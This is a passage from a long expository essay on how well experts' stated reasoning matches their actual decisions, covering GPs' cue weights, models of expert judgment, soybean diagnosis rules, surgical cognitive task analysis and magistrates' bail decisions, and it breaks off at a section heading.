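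Harries, Evans and Dennis gave a similar test to 32 GPs about ten months after their original decisions. Each GP saw 12 bar charts of weights and chose three that might be theirs, so a guess would succeed 25% of the time. According to Harries's thesis, 17 of 30 GPs picked the weights inferred from their decisions about the cholesterol drug, and 18 of 30 picked the weights they had stated. For migraine drugs, 12 of 30 picked their inferred weights and 12 of 30 picked their stated weights.

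The GPs did better than chance, but this doesn't show that they had accurate self-knowledge they couldn't express. A GP who remembers one or two distinctive features of their own decisions can often pick the right chart. GPs who recognised their inferred weights also didn't have significantly better self-insight on the original measure.

### When too few cases hide a cue

The claim that experts use only a few cues usually rests on significance tests, and a test can miss a cue that the expert uses. Beckstead gives an example with six cues and 30 cases. One cue has an estimated weight of 0.267 and a standard error (the typical error in such an estimate) of 0.146. Dividing the weight by its standard error gives 1.83, short of the 2.07 needed for significance, so a researcher might report that the person judging the cases ignored the cue.

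But if the true weight is exactly 0.267, a study of this size would detect it only 41.8% of the time. This probability is called the study's *power*. Ten more cases of the same kind would reduce the standard error to 0.122 and raise the ratio to 2.19, making the cue significant. Thirty cases were therefore too few to conclude that the judge ignored the cue. These figures assume that the estimated weight is correct, so they don't prove that the judge used it.

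A study of seven livestock judges shows how much significance tests can distort counts of the cues experts use. When the judges rated 128 invented breeding pigs, they appeared to use an average of 10.1 of 11 cues. When they made only 16 judgments, from photographs, they appeared to use 0.9. The researchers attributed the difference to correlations among the features of the photographed pigs. Beckstead recalculated the effect sizes and found that many cues were more strongly related to the judgments of photographs, but there were too few of those judgments for the tests to detect the relationships. The count also depends on the threshold for significance. Beckstead notes that 26 psychiatrists prescribing a drug appeared to use an average of 2.4, 1.9 or 1.0 symptoms as the threshold became stricter.

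Harries's GPs judged 130 patients, more than the 80 or 90 cases that one textbook suggests, but some of the 26 GPs who seemed to ignore family history may have given it a weight too small for the test to detect. The average weights avoid this problem because they don't depend on a threshold. On average, the GPs rated the importance of family history at 6.2 out of 10 and cholesterol at 8.7, which implies that family history was about 70% as important. Its average inferred weight was 0.06, about a sixth of cholesterol's 0.38. These weights are also not squared, so the gap can't be due to the choice of measure that made Slovic's brokers look bad. Beckstead's objection weakens claims about how many cues experts use, but not the finding that these doctors overrated some of them.

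### Why a model of an expert can beat the expert

The weights inferred from an expert's judgments form a simple model trained on that expert's choices. When the correct answer is known, such as a patient's confirmed diagnosis, the model is often more accurate than the expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, worked out when this should happen and looked for it in the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to use personality test scores to tell psychotic from neurotic patients. Dawes (1971), in *A Case Study of Graduate Admissions*, found that a model of an admissions committee's judgments predicted applicants' success better than the committee did.

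A model of an expert can be more accurate than the expert because it copies the expert's weights but not the expert's inconsistency. Suppose the physician rates a patient 65 in the morning and an identical patient 50 when tired. Such fluctuations have nothing to do with the patients, so they make the physician less accurate. Over many cases they largely average out of the regression, and the resulting equation gives identical patients identical ratings.

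Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, use a formula that separates the sources of an expert's accuracy:

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here $r_a$ is accuracy, the correlation between the expert's judgments and the true outcomes. The formula uses two equations, one that predicts the outcomes from the cues and one that predicts the expert's judgments from the same cues. $G$ measures how closely the two equations' predictions agree, $R_e$ measures how well the cues predict the outcomes, and $R_s$ measures how consistently the expert's judgments follow the second equation. $C$ is the correlation between the two equations' errors. It is positive when the expert picks up something useful that the equations leave out, such as a cue the researcher didn't record.

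Replacing the expert with the equation makes consistency perfect but removes the contribution of $C$, so accuracy becomes $G R_e$. Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. On average, people's judgments correlated 0.55 with the outcomes, and the models of those people would have correlated 0.64.

The formula also shows how much a judge would need to know beyond the recorded cues to beat the model. With the average values of 0.81 for $G$, 0.79 for $R_e$ and 0.80 for $R_s$, the judge beats the model only if $C$ is above about 0.35, and the actual average was 0.05. For tasks in which the judges were experts, the threshold is about 0.23 and the average $C$ was 0.17. These are rough figures based on averages, but they suggest that expertise brings people much closer to matching their models' accuracy.

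In the meta-analysis, the model's advantage was also smaller when judges had more expertise, and when they had to find or assess the cues themselves instead of receiving them from the researcher. A physician who notices that a patient looks frightened may be using information that the model doesn't include. Most of the tasks came from laboratories. Karelaia and Hogarth also acknowledge that only tests on new cases can properly establish how accurate such models are.

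The exact weights an expert gives each cue may matter little. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that even models with random weights beat real judges, as long as each cue counted in the right direction. Much of the models' advantage may therefore come from using sensible cues and combining them consistently, and a developer could do both with stated reasons. Harries's GPs overrated several cues, but they rarely dismissed one that influenced them. A rubric with roughly the right criteria, applied consistently, might outperform the expert who wrote it, even if its points don't match the weights implied by that expert's decisions.

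Consistency does not correct errors that the expert makes every time. If an admissions committee always overvalues applicants from famous universities, a model of the committee will overvalue them too. With enough recorded outcomes, a developer can avoid copying the bias by fitting the weights to those outcomes instead of to the committee's choices. Dawes's admissions study found that a weighted sum of the information available to the committee predicted success better than the committee did. The experts then only need to identify which information is worth collecting.

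### When there is no outcome to check

Outcomes can show how much diabetes raises the risk of a heart attack, but not whether a doctor should withhold a drug from a patient who keeps smoking, because that depends partly on what the doctor thinks patients owe to their own health. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) discusses using equal weights to decide which bullet the Denver police should carry. Tests can measure a bullet's effects, but how much weight each effect deserves is a value judgment.

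In such cases nobody can show that a model of the expert is more accurate than the expert, which makes smoothing out the expert's choices riskier. A regression treats any departure from the inferred weights as error, whether it is a lapse or a justified exception that the cues don't capture.

Asking the expert to judge the same cases again some weeks later would help to tell lapses from exceptions made for a reason. If the expert doesn't repeat a departure, it was probably a lapse, and the model should leave it out. If the expert makes the same exception again, the developer can ask why. The answer may be a rationalisation, as some of Broker A's explanations may have been, but it may also reveal a missing cue. The developer can then test whether adding that cue improves predictions of the expert's decisions in new cases.

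## Soybean diagnosis by experts' rules and by rules learned from cases

An expert who divides 100 points among cues gives a developer only weights. Experts can also state whole rules, such as which signs must occur together for them to diagnose a disease. In the 1970s and 1980s engineers built *expert systems*, programs that give advice by applying such rules. They usually got the rules by interviewing specialists.

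Bloomfield writes in *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction* that the interviews could take months, largely because experts found it hard to put what they knew into words. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum called this the bottleneck problem of applied AI. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, blamed the bottleneck for how few expert systems were making money. He also noticed that experts train apprentices mostly by showing them carefully chosen examples rather than by reciting rules, and he thought a program could learn an expert's rules from examples too.

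Researchers at the University of Illinois tried both methods on soybean diseases. *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples* (Michalski and Chilausky, 1999), a reprint of a 1980 paper, reports that rules learned from examples diagnosed a few hundred test cases better than the experts' own rules did.

### Two kinds of rule

*A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) explains how both sets of rules worked. For the first set, plant pathologists described how they diagnose each disease, and engineers encoded the descriptions. For the second, a program learned the rules from a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed. The rules used features a grower could check in the field without a microscope, such as the time of year, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves.

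The pathologists' rule for powdery mildew has three significant signs: it is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and mildew is growing on their upper surface. It also has two confirmatory signs: below-normal rainfall and normal or higher temperature.

A plant can meet the induced rule for purple seed stain in two ways. The first requires normal leaves and seeds that are abnormal but of normal size. The second requires eight signs, including discoloured seeds, normal height and only minor damage. The first doesn't include colour, although a pathologist describing purple seed stain would surely mention it. The program only had to tell the disease apart from the others in its examples, and for some plants it could do that without colour.

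### Scoring one plant

The system scores how well a plant matches each rule on a scale from 0 to 1. In the pathologists' rules, significant signs together carry a weight of 0.8 and confirmatory signs a weight of 0.2. A sign usually counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The system averages the signs within each group.

Michalski and colleagues work through a plant that a grower finds in August, in weather with normal rainfall and temperature. Its leaves are abnormal and falling early, with mildew on the upper surface. All three significant signs of powdery mildew are present. Of the two confirmatory signs, the temperature fits but the rainfall doesn't. The score is

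$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.90$$

The rule for downy mildew has eight significant signs, and this plant meets seven. The exception is that the mildew should be on the lower surface of the leaves. One of the two confirmatory signs, early leaf fall, is present, while the other, malformed leaves, is not. The score is

$$0.8 \times \tfrac{7}{8} + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.80$$

Michalski and colleagues give 0.79, apparently because they averaged seven signs instead of the eight they list. The system rejects any disease that scores below 0.65 and lists those within 0.2 of the best score, so it would list powdery mildew first and downy mildew as an alternative. If the mildew were on the lower surface, downy mildew would score 0.90 and powdery mildew about 0.63, too low to list.

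This scoring doesn't quite match the reasoning it was meant to encode. According to Michalski and colleagues, a plant that lacks any one of the significant signs of downy mildew probably has something else. But the system averages the eight significant signs, so each adds only 0.8 ÷ 8 = 0.1 to the score. Each of the two confirmatory signs adds 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.1, so missing a significant sign lowers the score no more than missing a confirmatory one.

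The engineers had also tried taking the lowest value in each group instead of the average. The same plant would then score 0 for downy mildew, because its mildew is on the wrong side of the leaf. They chose averaging because it worked best in their experiments, and they assumed the weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The "experts' rules" in the comparison therefore combine what the pathologists said with the engineers' decisions about how to calculate scores from it.

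### The results

Michalski and colleagues tested both sets of rules on 340 cases.

| | Experts' rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease somewhere on the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases listed | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The experts' rules almost always listed the correct disease. Most of their errors were in the ranking, which depended heavily on the scoring scheme. Harries's GPs were likewise better at naming the cues that mattered than at weighting them. In the soybean rules, though, the engineers may be partly responsible for the poor weighting.

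Michie describes an earlier version of the experiment, from the mid-1970s, in which the expert rules came from the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen. Jacobsen's rules diagnosed 83% of 376 new cases correctly, while the rules learned from cases got all but one right. He then worked hard on his rules and raised their accuracy to 93%. Structured interviews like those researchers later used with surgeons might have improved them further.

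Jacobsen eventually adopted the induced rules as his own reference material. If Michie's account is right, an expert endorsed rules that he had been unable to state himself. But Michie had an interest in telling this story. Bratko and Michie disclose in *Some comments on rule induction* that Michie was a director of a company selling software that learned rules from examples.

### Whether the comparison was fair

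A diagnosis counted as correct if it matched a pathologist's, and the program had induced its rules from diagnoses of the same kind. If pathologists regularly mistook one disease for another, the induced rules would repeat the mistake and be scored as correct. The pathologists may also have relied on signs that weren't on the list of features. A program can partly make up for a missing sign by using listed features that tend to occur with it, but a pathologist describing how to diagnose the disease has no reason to mention those substitutes.

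Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, point out that the learning program already contained knowledge derived from experts. The experiment therefore compared experts' statements alone with a mixture of statements and cases. It is still good evidence that cases add something, but it doesn't show how well a program would do from cases alone.

Around 1990, Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, tried to check the published results by scoring some cases by hand with the experts' rules. In letters and a note reproduced in *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn and Edwards, 1992), she reports that she couldn't reproduce the results, even for a simple rule such as the one for brown stem rot.

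Her data came from a public archive and evidently differed from the originals. They listed 144 cases in which the stem was normal but the plant had lodged, or fallen over. Edwards concluded that someone had probably swapped the codes for "yes" and "no". Only the rule for brown stem rot depended on lodging, so the swap may explain why that rule gave her trouble. Her failure to reproduce the results is therefore weak evidence against the original scores, but it means nobody can confirm them from the public file.

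Edwards also found that the two sets of rules contradict each other about phyllosticta leaf spot. The experts' rule requires normal or above-normal rainfall, while the induced rule requires normal or below-normal rainfall. In the public data, rainfall was normal in six cases of the disease and low in four, which fits the induced rule. In another file that Michalski's group sent her, it was normal in nine cases and high in eight, which fits the experts' rule. She couldn't tell which file was right. So an expert's rule can score worse because the data used to test it are wrong.

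An expert's rule can also score worse because someone wrote it down wrongly. The experts' rule for rhizoctonia root rot requires below-normal rainfall, but all ten public cases of the disease had above-normal rainfall, as did 10 of the 17 in the other file. Only one case across both files had below-normal rainfall. Edwards reversed the condition before running her analyses. The pathologists may have been mistaken, but a single reversed sign in the encoding would have had the same effect.

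### Learning from what people do

By 1985, Michie's laboratory had switched to building expert systems only from examples. Bloomfield doubted that this removed the bottleneck, because someone still had to choose the examples and decide which features to record. He asked why we should assume that experts who can't explain their judgment can pick cases that represent it.

He gave a commercial rule-learning program ten points on a graph, four of which lay on the line where *x* equals *y*. The program divided the graph into blocks labelled "yes" or "no", and would classify a new point by the block it fell in, but it didn't find the rule "*x* equals *y*". Bratko and Michie replied that no rule, whether written by a person or a program, can go beyond the language available for expressing it. The program would have found the simple rule if someone had given it a feature for whether the two numbers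 were equal. This is a fair defence of the software, but it implies that a person has to supply the right concept.

Other researchers recorded experts at work instead of asking them for examples. In *Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992), three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times along a set route, from take-off to landing. The simulator logged each movement of the controls and the state of the aircraft a moment earlier, to allow for reaction time. A learning program turned the roughly 90,000 records into rules for an autopilot, such as pulling back on the stick during take-off until the nose rises past a certain angle.

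The researchers built a separate autopilot for each person because people flew differently. One pilot might hold altitude with the throttle and another with the elevator, the control that tilts the nose up or down. The autopilots flew more smoothly than the people they had learned from because the program discarded many of the pilots' inconsistent movements. Goldberg's and Dawes's models of expert judgment also benefited from leaving out the experts' inconsistencies.

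But the autopilots could fail completely in situations outside their training data. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, say this was because the autopilots had no representation of goals. An autopilot had rules for moving the stick in familiar conditions but could not work out a new way to reach the runway. Even the original version relied on some stated knowledge, because the researchers divided the flight into seven stages, told the pilots what the stages were and wrote the code that switched between them.

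*Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) compares what people could do with what they could describe. Students learned to move a simulated cart while balancing a pole on it. They saw only four moving bars and didn't know what they were controlling. Two who succeeded then spent about a week trying to write programs that used their strategies, but every program failed. Later, one of them gave a learning program two ten-second recordings of his control movements, and it produced several controllers that worked. By then he knew what the system was and had made the recordings carefully, so the two attempts weren't strictly comparable.

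The new controllers worked but didn't reproduce his style. They switched the direction of the push about five times as often as he did. Bratko got a simpler account of the student's strategy by describing the recordings in terms closer to people's own, such as whether the pole was leaning left and which way they had last pushed. People's descriptions were too vague to run as programs, but they helped identify which information a program should use.

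### When the answer is a value judgment

Rainfall records from infected fields could settle the disagreement about phyllosticta leaf spot, but no similar check can settle how much a lecturer's teaching method should matter compared with their attitude to students. Ben-David and Mandel used that question for their own comparison. Business students each graded about 95 invented lecturers on four qualities, then tried to write rules that matched their grades. The researchers trained a small neural network on 70% of each student's grades and tested both the network and the student's rules on the rest.

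The network predicted the grades better than the student's own rules did for all 14 students who finished. Its typical error was a little over half a step on a five-step scale, compared with a little over one step for the rules. But the students, though used to rating lecturers, were not experienced decision-makers. The researchers also treated the students' first set of rules as final, whereas engineers normally revise an expert's rules over a long period.

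The comparison also treated the students' grades as the correct answers. Jacobsen could justify switching to the induced rules because they diagnosed more plants correctly, but a student whose rules and grades disagreed would have no such reason to side with the grades. A student who saw that a lecturer's charm had influenced the grades more than the rules allowed might rewrite the rules to fit the grades, or might decide that the grades had been unfair and change them.

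## What surgeons leave out when they explain an operation

Barry Jacobsen made his soybean rules more accurate by revising them, so his first version can't have contained everything he was able to say. That raises a doubt about any comparison between experts' statements and their choices, because the statements may have been poorly collected. Surgeons are a good group to check this with because they teach by explaining operations aloud. Researchers can film them, interview them afterwards and count what the first explanation left out.

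### Why practised skill is hard to describe

Psychologists distinguish declarative knowledge (knowing facts) from procedural knowledge (knowing how to do something). The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) gives changing a flat tyre and touch-typing as examples of procedural knowledge. Many touch-typists can't say which letter is to the left of G without moving their fingers.

A trainee surgeon first learns facts, such as where to cut and what to feel for. With practice the steps become automatic and, as Ericsson and Simon argued, harder to report. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues write in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008) that experts leave out steps because they have "literally lost access" to them.

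Surgeons may leave out some steps because they seem too obvious to mention. The colonoscopy checklist that Sullivan and colleagues drew up, for example, includes obtaining the patient's consent and making sure the equipment works. A surgeon who doesn't mention these steps can probably still recall them.

### How the interview works

*Cognitive task analysis* is a family of methods, mostly interviews, for finding out what skilled people notice and decide while they work. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, contrast it with older interviews that record what someone did in an incident. Cognitive task analysis uses the incident only to find out what the person was thinking.

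In one common version, the critical decision method, the interviewer first helps the expert choose an incident. An online guide from Global Cognition recommends one of the toughest the expert has faced. Routine cases are less useful because the expert may have had nothing to decide. Suppose a surgeon chooses the case of a patient whose throat was swelling shut after an accident. The surgeon tells the whole story, and the interviewer arranges it on a timeline: the patient arrives, two attempts to pass a breathing tube through the mouth fail, the oxygen level drops, and the surgeon cuts into the neck.

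The interviewer then goes back to each decision. If the surgeon has said only "so we went in through the neck", the interviewer asks what showed that it was time to stop trying to go through the mouth, what else the surgeon considered, what would have justified waiting, and where a junior doctor would have gone wrong. The surgeon might answer that the mask was no longer getting air into the lungs, and that a junior would have tried the mouth a third time. These answers add the decision, the cue behind it and a mistake to avoid to an account that had only described an action. Analysts often enter them in what Brown and colleagues call a cognitive demands table, which lists the hard parts of the task with the cues, strategies and common errors for each.

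All this also takes a skilled interviewer. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) describes a simpler set of methods, first published in 1998, for interviewers with no training in cognitive psychology. The interviewer sketches the task with the expert, uses a list of prompts to ask for examples of expertise, then talks through a simulated incident.

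An expert explaining a case from months ago may be reconstructing it rather than remembering it. In *Getting Inside the Expert's Head*, White, Braund and colleagues (2018) had four doctors wear eye-tracking glasses while they led the treatment of badly injured patients. Within a week, each doctor watched the recording, which showed where he had been looking, and described what he had been thinking. All four said this uncovered thinking they had been unaware of. Their response is encouraging, but it is another self-report, and people in the choice-blindness experiments were also satisfied with explanations that couldn't have been right.

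Researchers who want to teach an operation usually organise the interview around the procedure instead of a single incident. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, did this for the cricothyrotomy, the emergency operation in the example above, which opens the airway through the front of the neck. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately about when to operate and when not to, the equipment, the actions, the decisions, and the conditions for choosing each alternative. Each surgeon corrected the write-up of their own interview. The researchers then merged the corrected versions into one document and sent it to all six for another round of revision.

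### Counting the omissions

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much of the same operation experts explain without help. The researchers filmed three experts teaching it, then interviewed them and three more surgeons, and drew up a "gold standard" list of 46 steps. On average, the three teachers left out more than half of the steps.

| Kind of step | Number on the list | Average number omitted while teaching |
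|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

Even when the experts mentioned an action, they seldom explained how to carry it out. They did so for only 3.6 of the 27.

By these figures, the experts covered about 40% of the list while teaching. They covered 44% when they described the operation again at the start of the interview, before any prompting, and 66% once the interviewer began asking specific questions. A second attempt in a quiet room added little by itself, which suggests that most of the later gain came from the questions, not the extra time.

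The colonoscopy study by Sullivan and colleagues has a similar pattern. Three surgeons, all known as outstanding teachers, thought aloud while a trainee watched them examine a patient's bowel. The researchers had told them to be as thorough as possible. The most thorough surgeon mentioned 61% of the 26 essential steps, explained how to do 50%, and mentioned 43% of the decision points. The other two mentioned about half of the steps, explained how to do fewer than a third, and mentioned 25% and 38% of the decision points.

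In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, ten trauma surgeons described how to place an emergency shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past a damaged vessel. Four worked from memory, and five had visual aids and surgical instruments. The researchers chose the tenth at random for a cognitive task analysis interview. That interview produced a more accurate and complete description than those of the unaided surgeons, who omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Heavy use of the instruments made descriptions more complete. Holding a clamp presumably reminds surgeons what to do with it, but it seems less likely to remind them of a reason not to operate.

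The interview group had only one surgeon, so we can't tell whether its results came from the method or from that surgeon. Choosing the surgeon at random kept the researchers from picking the one who explains things best, but they could still have drawn an unusual one by chance. Richard Clark and Maura Sullivan worked on all three studies, so the agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it would be if rival groups had run them.

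Still, experts seem able to access much of the knowledge they leave out, since the interviewers recovered many of the missing steps just by asking the same experts about them. Some knowledge may be out of reach, though. Even with prompting, the cricothyrotomy experts each missed about a third of the list.

### What counts as a complete description

All these percentages depend on the list. Sullivan and colleagues found no established standard for colonoscopy, so they built the list from interviews with the three surgeons they were scoring. Anything that didn't come up in the interviews is missing from the list, so no surgeon could lose marks for leaving it out.

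Suppose an expert names 20 of the 46 steps in a cricothyrotomy, an omission rate of 57%. If the operation has 60 steps worth knowing, and the expert named none of the extra 14, the true rate is 67%. But if 10 of the 26 steps the expert skipped are unnecessary, the true rate is 44%. An interviewer who keeps asking for more steps will tend to get more, and the studies count every addition that reaches the list as knowledge recovered. A reader couldn't tell from these scores whether a surgeon had made up a step to satisfy the interviewer. Other surgeons reviewing the list should catch harmful made-up steps, but they could easily miss one that is plausible and useless.

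Starting from another source can partly fix this. *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development* describes a study of inserting a catheter into a neck vein, in which the researchers listed steps from published literature before adding what the expert said. Textbooks have gaps too, since experts write them. Watching the video and writing down what the surgeon's hands do is a better check for actions, but it shows less about decisions. A surgeon who considers a second attempt through the mouth and rejects it looks the same on film as one who never thought of it.

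### How many experts are enough

Sullivan and colleagues used three surgeons because research in other fields suggested that two to five were enough. A rough calculation from the cricothyrotomy figures gives a similar answer. If a prompted expert covers 66% of the list and experts miss steps independently of each other, the share that *n* experts cover between them is

$$1 - 0.34^{\,n}$$

With prompting, two experts together cover 88%, three cover 96% and four cover nearly 99%. Without prompting, one expert covers 44%, two cover 69% and six cover 97%. By this estimate, one careful interview covers about as much as two unaided accounts.

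However, experts don't miss steps independently. If practice makes the same movements automatic for every surgeon, they will all tend to leave out the same ones, and a fourth or fifth interview will add less than the formula implies. A newly qualified surgeon, who still has to think about those movements, might then be more useful to interview than another veteran.

Researchers often stop interviewing when they hear nothing new. White and colleagues found all their themes in the first seven cases, and three more added none. But the themes were broad, such as handling uncertainty, and all ten cases came from four doctors at one hospital. Listing detailed steps, or the ways in which experts disagree, would take more cases. Larger samples are feasible. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues adapted the interviews for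 102 anaesthetists who had each worked through simulated emergencies.

### Whether trainees learn more from elicited knowledge

If the extra material is real knowledge, people taught from it should perform better. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to learn cricothyrotomy from either the usual course or one based on their six interviews. Five surgeons who didn't know which course anyone had taken then watched the trainees operate on a model. The interview group averaged 17.75 out of 19, and the others averaged 15.14. The groups did not differ significantly on a written test of knowledge.

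The 19 points came from a checklist based on the same interviews as the course, so the group that took it had in effect studied the marking scheme. That group's instructor had also been one of the surgeons interviewed, while the other group's instructor had seen none of the material. The trial shows that people can learn the list, but not that following it more closely improves the operation.

Edwards, Coombs and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, reviewed 12 studies with 327 participants. They expressed each result as a standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. In the cricothyrotomy trial, the gap was 2.61 points and the spread about 2.4, giving a difference of about 1.1. Pooling four trials for each outcome, they estimated the benefit at 1.36 for knowledge of the procedure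 and 2.06 for technique. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 2.06 means the average trainee taught from interviews did better than about 98% of those taught conventionally.

Few changes in teaching have effects that large, which is a reason for suspicion. The trials were small, some didn't test participants' ability beforehand, and Edwards and colleagues had some concern about bias across the studies. The two groups often received different kinds of teaching as well as different content. In *Trauma simulation training*, Bhattacharyya, Sugand and colleagues (2018) gave 11 students a multimedia tool based on three surgeons' knowledge of how to fix a broken thigh bone with a nail, and gave another 11 a standard printed manual. The first group could have done better because of the videos alone. In *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, Feldon and Stowe criticize earlier studies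 more generally for not separating the effect of the content's source from that of the lesson's design.

One trial in the review taught two groups content from the same kind of interviews, one through a study day and the other through multimedia, and found no difference between them. The medium may therefore matter less than critics fear, but a trial that kept the lesson design fixed and varied only the source of the content would be more informative.

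Who is learning also matters. In the two trials of technique that tested only medical students, those taught from interviews did no better than the rest. Students do seem to learn the facts. *Cognitive Training in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports a trial of 100 students in which users of a surgical app scored 89% on a multiple-choice test, against 76% for those who watched a video lecture. But Edwards and colleagues point out that published trials of this app don't explain how its makers obtained the experts' knowledge. They also suspect that students need some surgical experience before detailed advice on decisions helps them. A language model has presumably read a lot about surgery but never performed any, so it isn't obvious whether it resembles the students or more experienced trainees.

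The most convincing tests use an outcome that doesn't come from the interviews. Only one study in the review reported results for real patients, who were having catheters put into large veins. There were two complications among patients of the conventionally trained doctors and none in the other group, too few to tell the methods apart. Militello reports that training based on interviews about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, improved doctors' recognition of the condition and patients' outcomes at a children's hospital. Outside medicine, LearnLab's *Cognitive task analysis* page cites a 1987 study of people who sort day-old chicks by sex, a skill well known for being hard to explain. Researchers analysed what the experts look at, and a short lesson based on this brought novices close to expert level. A chick's sex doesn't depend on anyone's checklist, so the cues the researchers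 identified must have been largely right.

### From an interview to a rubric

If a developer asks a surgeon to write a rubric unaided in an afternoon, it will probably include roughly half of the actions, few explanations of how to do them, and about a quarter of the decisions. Training on that rubric would reward a model for naming the incision but not for knowing when to stop trying to open an airway through the mouth. The gaps are worst where values are most likely to matter. In colonoscopy, for example, deciding how hard to push without causing harm involves a view about how much risk to the patient is acceptable.

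Harries's GPs made the opposite mistake, naming more cues than they used, probably because they were rating a ready-made list while the surgeons had to recall the items. An interview can recover missing items, but it would not fix the trouble the GPs had in judging how much weight each item carries. Only five of the 46 cricothyrotomy steps are decisions, so a rubric with one point per step would give those decisions a combined 11% of the marks. The interview method can't determine whether that is enough, so someone still has to judge.

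The work is also slow. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours of effort for each hour of expertise, even for trained analysts. That effort may be worthwhile for an emergency operation that thousands of doctors need to learn, but it is harder to justify for every kind of question a general-purpose model might face.

Merging experts' accounts helps when one surgeon forgets to mention testing the tube and another remembers, but it can hide disagreements about values. If one surgeon would operate on a frail patient and another would not, the document they revise until both accept it may contain only "consider the patient's condition". Campbell and colleagues had each surgeon approve an individual account before combining them. A developer who keeps the individual accounts can see who disagreed and about what, and can ask the surgeons directly about the disputed cases.

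## What bail decisions do and do not reveal about magistrates' values

Careful interviews can recover what experts forget to mention, but they may help less when experts describe one way of deciding and appear to use another. Magistrates in two English courts appeared to do this when a psychologist observed them in the late 1990s. Even a complete record of their decisions would not show what they were trying to achieve, which is a harder problem.

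### The duty and the hearing

When a court adjourns a criminal case, magistrates decide what happens to the defendant in the meantime. They can grant bail, grant it with conditions such as living at a certain address, or send the defendant to prison. Most magistrates are unpaid, have no legal qualifications and sit in small groups called benches, with a clerk to advise them on the law.

The Bail Act 1976 gives defendants a general right to bail. A court can refuse it if, for example, there are substantial grounds for believing that the defendant would abscond, commit an offence or interfere with witnesses. In judging those risks, magistrates have to consider the seriousness of the offence, the strength of the evidence, and the defendant's previous convictions, record on bail and ties to the community. They can also consider anything else that seems relevant, and the Act doesn't specify how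 much weight to give each factor.

*Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (Dhami, 2001) describes 342 hearings, 159 at a suburban court outside London and 183 at a court in the city. Dhami and a second observer recorded 25 cues for each case. Decisions took less than seven minutes on average in the suburban court and less than ten in the London one. The magistrates often lacked information they were required to consider under the Bail Act. Details of previous convictions were missing in about three-quarters of the cases, and the defendant's record on bail was missing in about four-fifths.

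Dhami later asked the magistrates to list the information they considered important. About half replied, mostly naming factors from the Act. Two from the suburban court mentioned the prosecution's request and two mentioned the previous court's decision. Nobody at either court mentioned what the police had decided.

### A rule of three questions

Yet three questions were enough to predict most of the suburban court's decisions:

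1. Did the prosecution oppose bail or ask for conditions?
2. Had an earlier bench imposed conditions or custody?
3. Had the police done so?

If the answer to any question is yes, the rule predicts conditions or custody. If every answer is no or unknown, it predicts release without conditions. Nothing after the first yes affects the prediction, so if the prosecutor has asked for conditions, the prediction is the same whether or not the defendant has a job, a family and a clean record. The rule for the London court began with whether the defendant had a previous conviction for a similar offence, followed by what the police and the earlier bench had decided.

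To build these rules, Dhami set aside 60 cases from each court and used the rest to rank the cues by how often defendants with a given feature received conditions or custody. The rule used the number of top cues that best fitted those decisions. Dhami then tested it on the 60 cases, and repeated the procedure with ten random splits. One alternative, Franklin's rule, is closer to what the Act seems to require, because it gave every cue a weight, added them up and predicted conditions or custody if the total passed a threshold.

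| Average accuracy on the cases set aside | Suburban court | London court |
|---|---|---|
| Short rule | 92% | 86% |
| Franklin's rule | 80% | 73% |
| For comparison: share of all cases with the commoner outcome | 59% | 54% |

The short rule beat its rivals in seven of the ten splits, but its accuracy in the London court varied a lot from one split to the next. The figures also treat conditional bail and custody as the same outcome, so they don't show how well the rule predicts who is held in custody.

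The comparison may also have been unfair to the method of weighing every cue. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, report a criticism by the psychologist Arndt Bröder that the short rule could use its best number of cues while weighing had to use them all. They let both methods use their best number on 639 sentences passed by two Israeli traffic judges, and the two predicted about equally well. Neither did very well. The short rule was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But it needed fewer than two cues on average, while weighing needed between six and nine. None of the cues was a prosecutor's request, so the study can't show whether bail courts defer to one.

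### Whether the magistrates were deferring

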